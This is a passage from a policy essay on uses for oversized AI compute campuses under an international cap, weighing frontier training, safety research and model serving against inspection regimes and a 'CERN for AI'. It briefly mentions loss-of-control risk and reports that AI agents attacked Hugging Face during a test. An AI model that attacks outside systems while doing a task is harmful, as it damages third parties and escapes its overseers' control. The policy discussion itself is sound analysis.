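|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Loss of control; great power for whoever directs the project | Yes |
| Training specialised scientific models | Models that help to design weapons; a general model disguised as a specialised one | Occasionally |
| Safety research on existing models | Theft of the models; findings that also make AI more capable | Probably not |
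| Serving existing models | Misuse by customers; faster AI research elsewhere; a secret switch to training | No |
| None: chips off or removed | Chips that end up at undeclared sites; pressure to restart | No |

Frontier training leaves by far the largest risk, though a careful project could reduce it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have when they help with AI research, and that human oversight grow as the research speeds up. These measures fit the danger that a joint project that automated its own research could move faster than a council meeting four times a year could oversee. But the board would set its own red lines, much as CERN chose its own safety reviewers.

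A joint body could take a middle course by building specialised models. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that joint projects should speed up helpful abilities as well as restrict dangerous ones. Forethought would accept slightly more risk from dangerous abilities in return for larger benefits, some of which could reduce extinction risk. Flare is probably harmless, because a model trained on particle collisions can't do much outside that field. A model trained on biology might be more dangerous, so inspectors would have to judge each case.

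Safety research seems like the obvious work for a joint body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Safety Project with its own computing resources and engineers, which would get access to models through agreements with the companies that make them. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* concludes that an international body is better suited to research on AI risks than national or local ones.

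Chatham House sees two difficulties with this. Researchers at a separate institute could fall behind because they'd depend on companies to tell them about the newest systems, and any model they had to copy for testing could leak. A conversion that brought in the company's engineers and models would ease the first problem. Both problems would shrink if nobody else were training frontier models, since the newest systems would then stop changing.

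Serving existing models is less risky than training new ones, but it still carries risks. Models can cause harm while they are running, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Customers can use a model's answers to train their own models at sites below the cap, and a campus that ran hundreds of thousands of AI programmers could speed up the search for better algorithms. The members would also have to make sure that the campus only served models.

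The safer uses don't need an oversized site, which weakens the case for conversion. Companies can serve customers from ten small campuses almost as well as from one big one, and safety researchers who study existing models rarely need a million chips at once. Frontier training most needs the whole campus, and it is what the cap was meant to stop. Conversion still has real advantages, because the buildings and power lines already exist and one large site is easier to watch than ten small ones. But these have to be weighed against the possibility that the members change their minds and start training.

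### Red lines first?

Some campaigners think these proposals are a distraction. One argues that governments should first agree on red lines (things no AI developer may do), then set up an inspection agency like the IAEA, and not pursue a "CERN for AI". On this view, enforcement and political will are missing, and another research centre would supply neither. The version politicians like, a new public laboratory, would probably be two or three generations behind the companies. A centre for safety research would have no power over anyone. The version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, seems the least likely to happen.

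The campaigner would support the merger and pause if they were seriously on offer, and he accepts that anyone who thinks research is the main shortage could reach a different conclusion. He also admits that the CERN idea has more money and political support in Europe than ever.

A converted campus avoids one of these criticisms because it would start with the newest chips, not hardware that is generations behind. It would also come after a red line, since the cap is one. But if the joint body also wanted the companies' staff and models, conversion would be close to merging the companies, and the campaigner is surely right that this is harder than founding a new institution.

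Belfield has argued that an inspection agency and a joint AI project would support each other. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, which describes a grant for his work, the agency would let countries accumulate many chips only if they made verifiable promises about safe use, while the joint project would centralise frontier training. The project could give countries a reason to accept inspectors, much as cheap reactor fuel was supposed to reward countries that gave up enrichment. However, diplomats have limited time, and the inspection agency would be useful on its own. Running the joint project without inspectors would be dangerous, because nobody could tell whether its members were also training models in secret.

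States could therefore agree on the cap and the inspections first and decide about conversion later. Until they decided, the owner of an oversized campus could keep it, provided the campus only ran existing models for customers and inspectors could verify this. Income from those customers would let the owner afford the wait.
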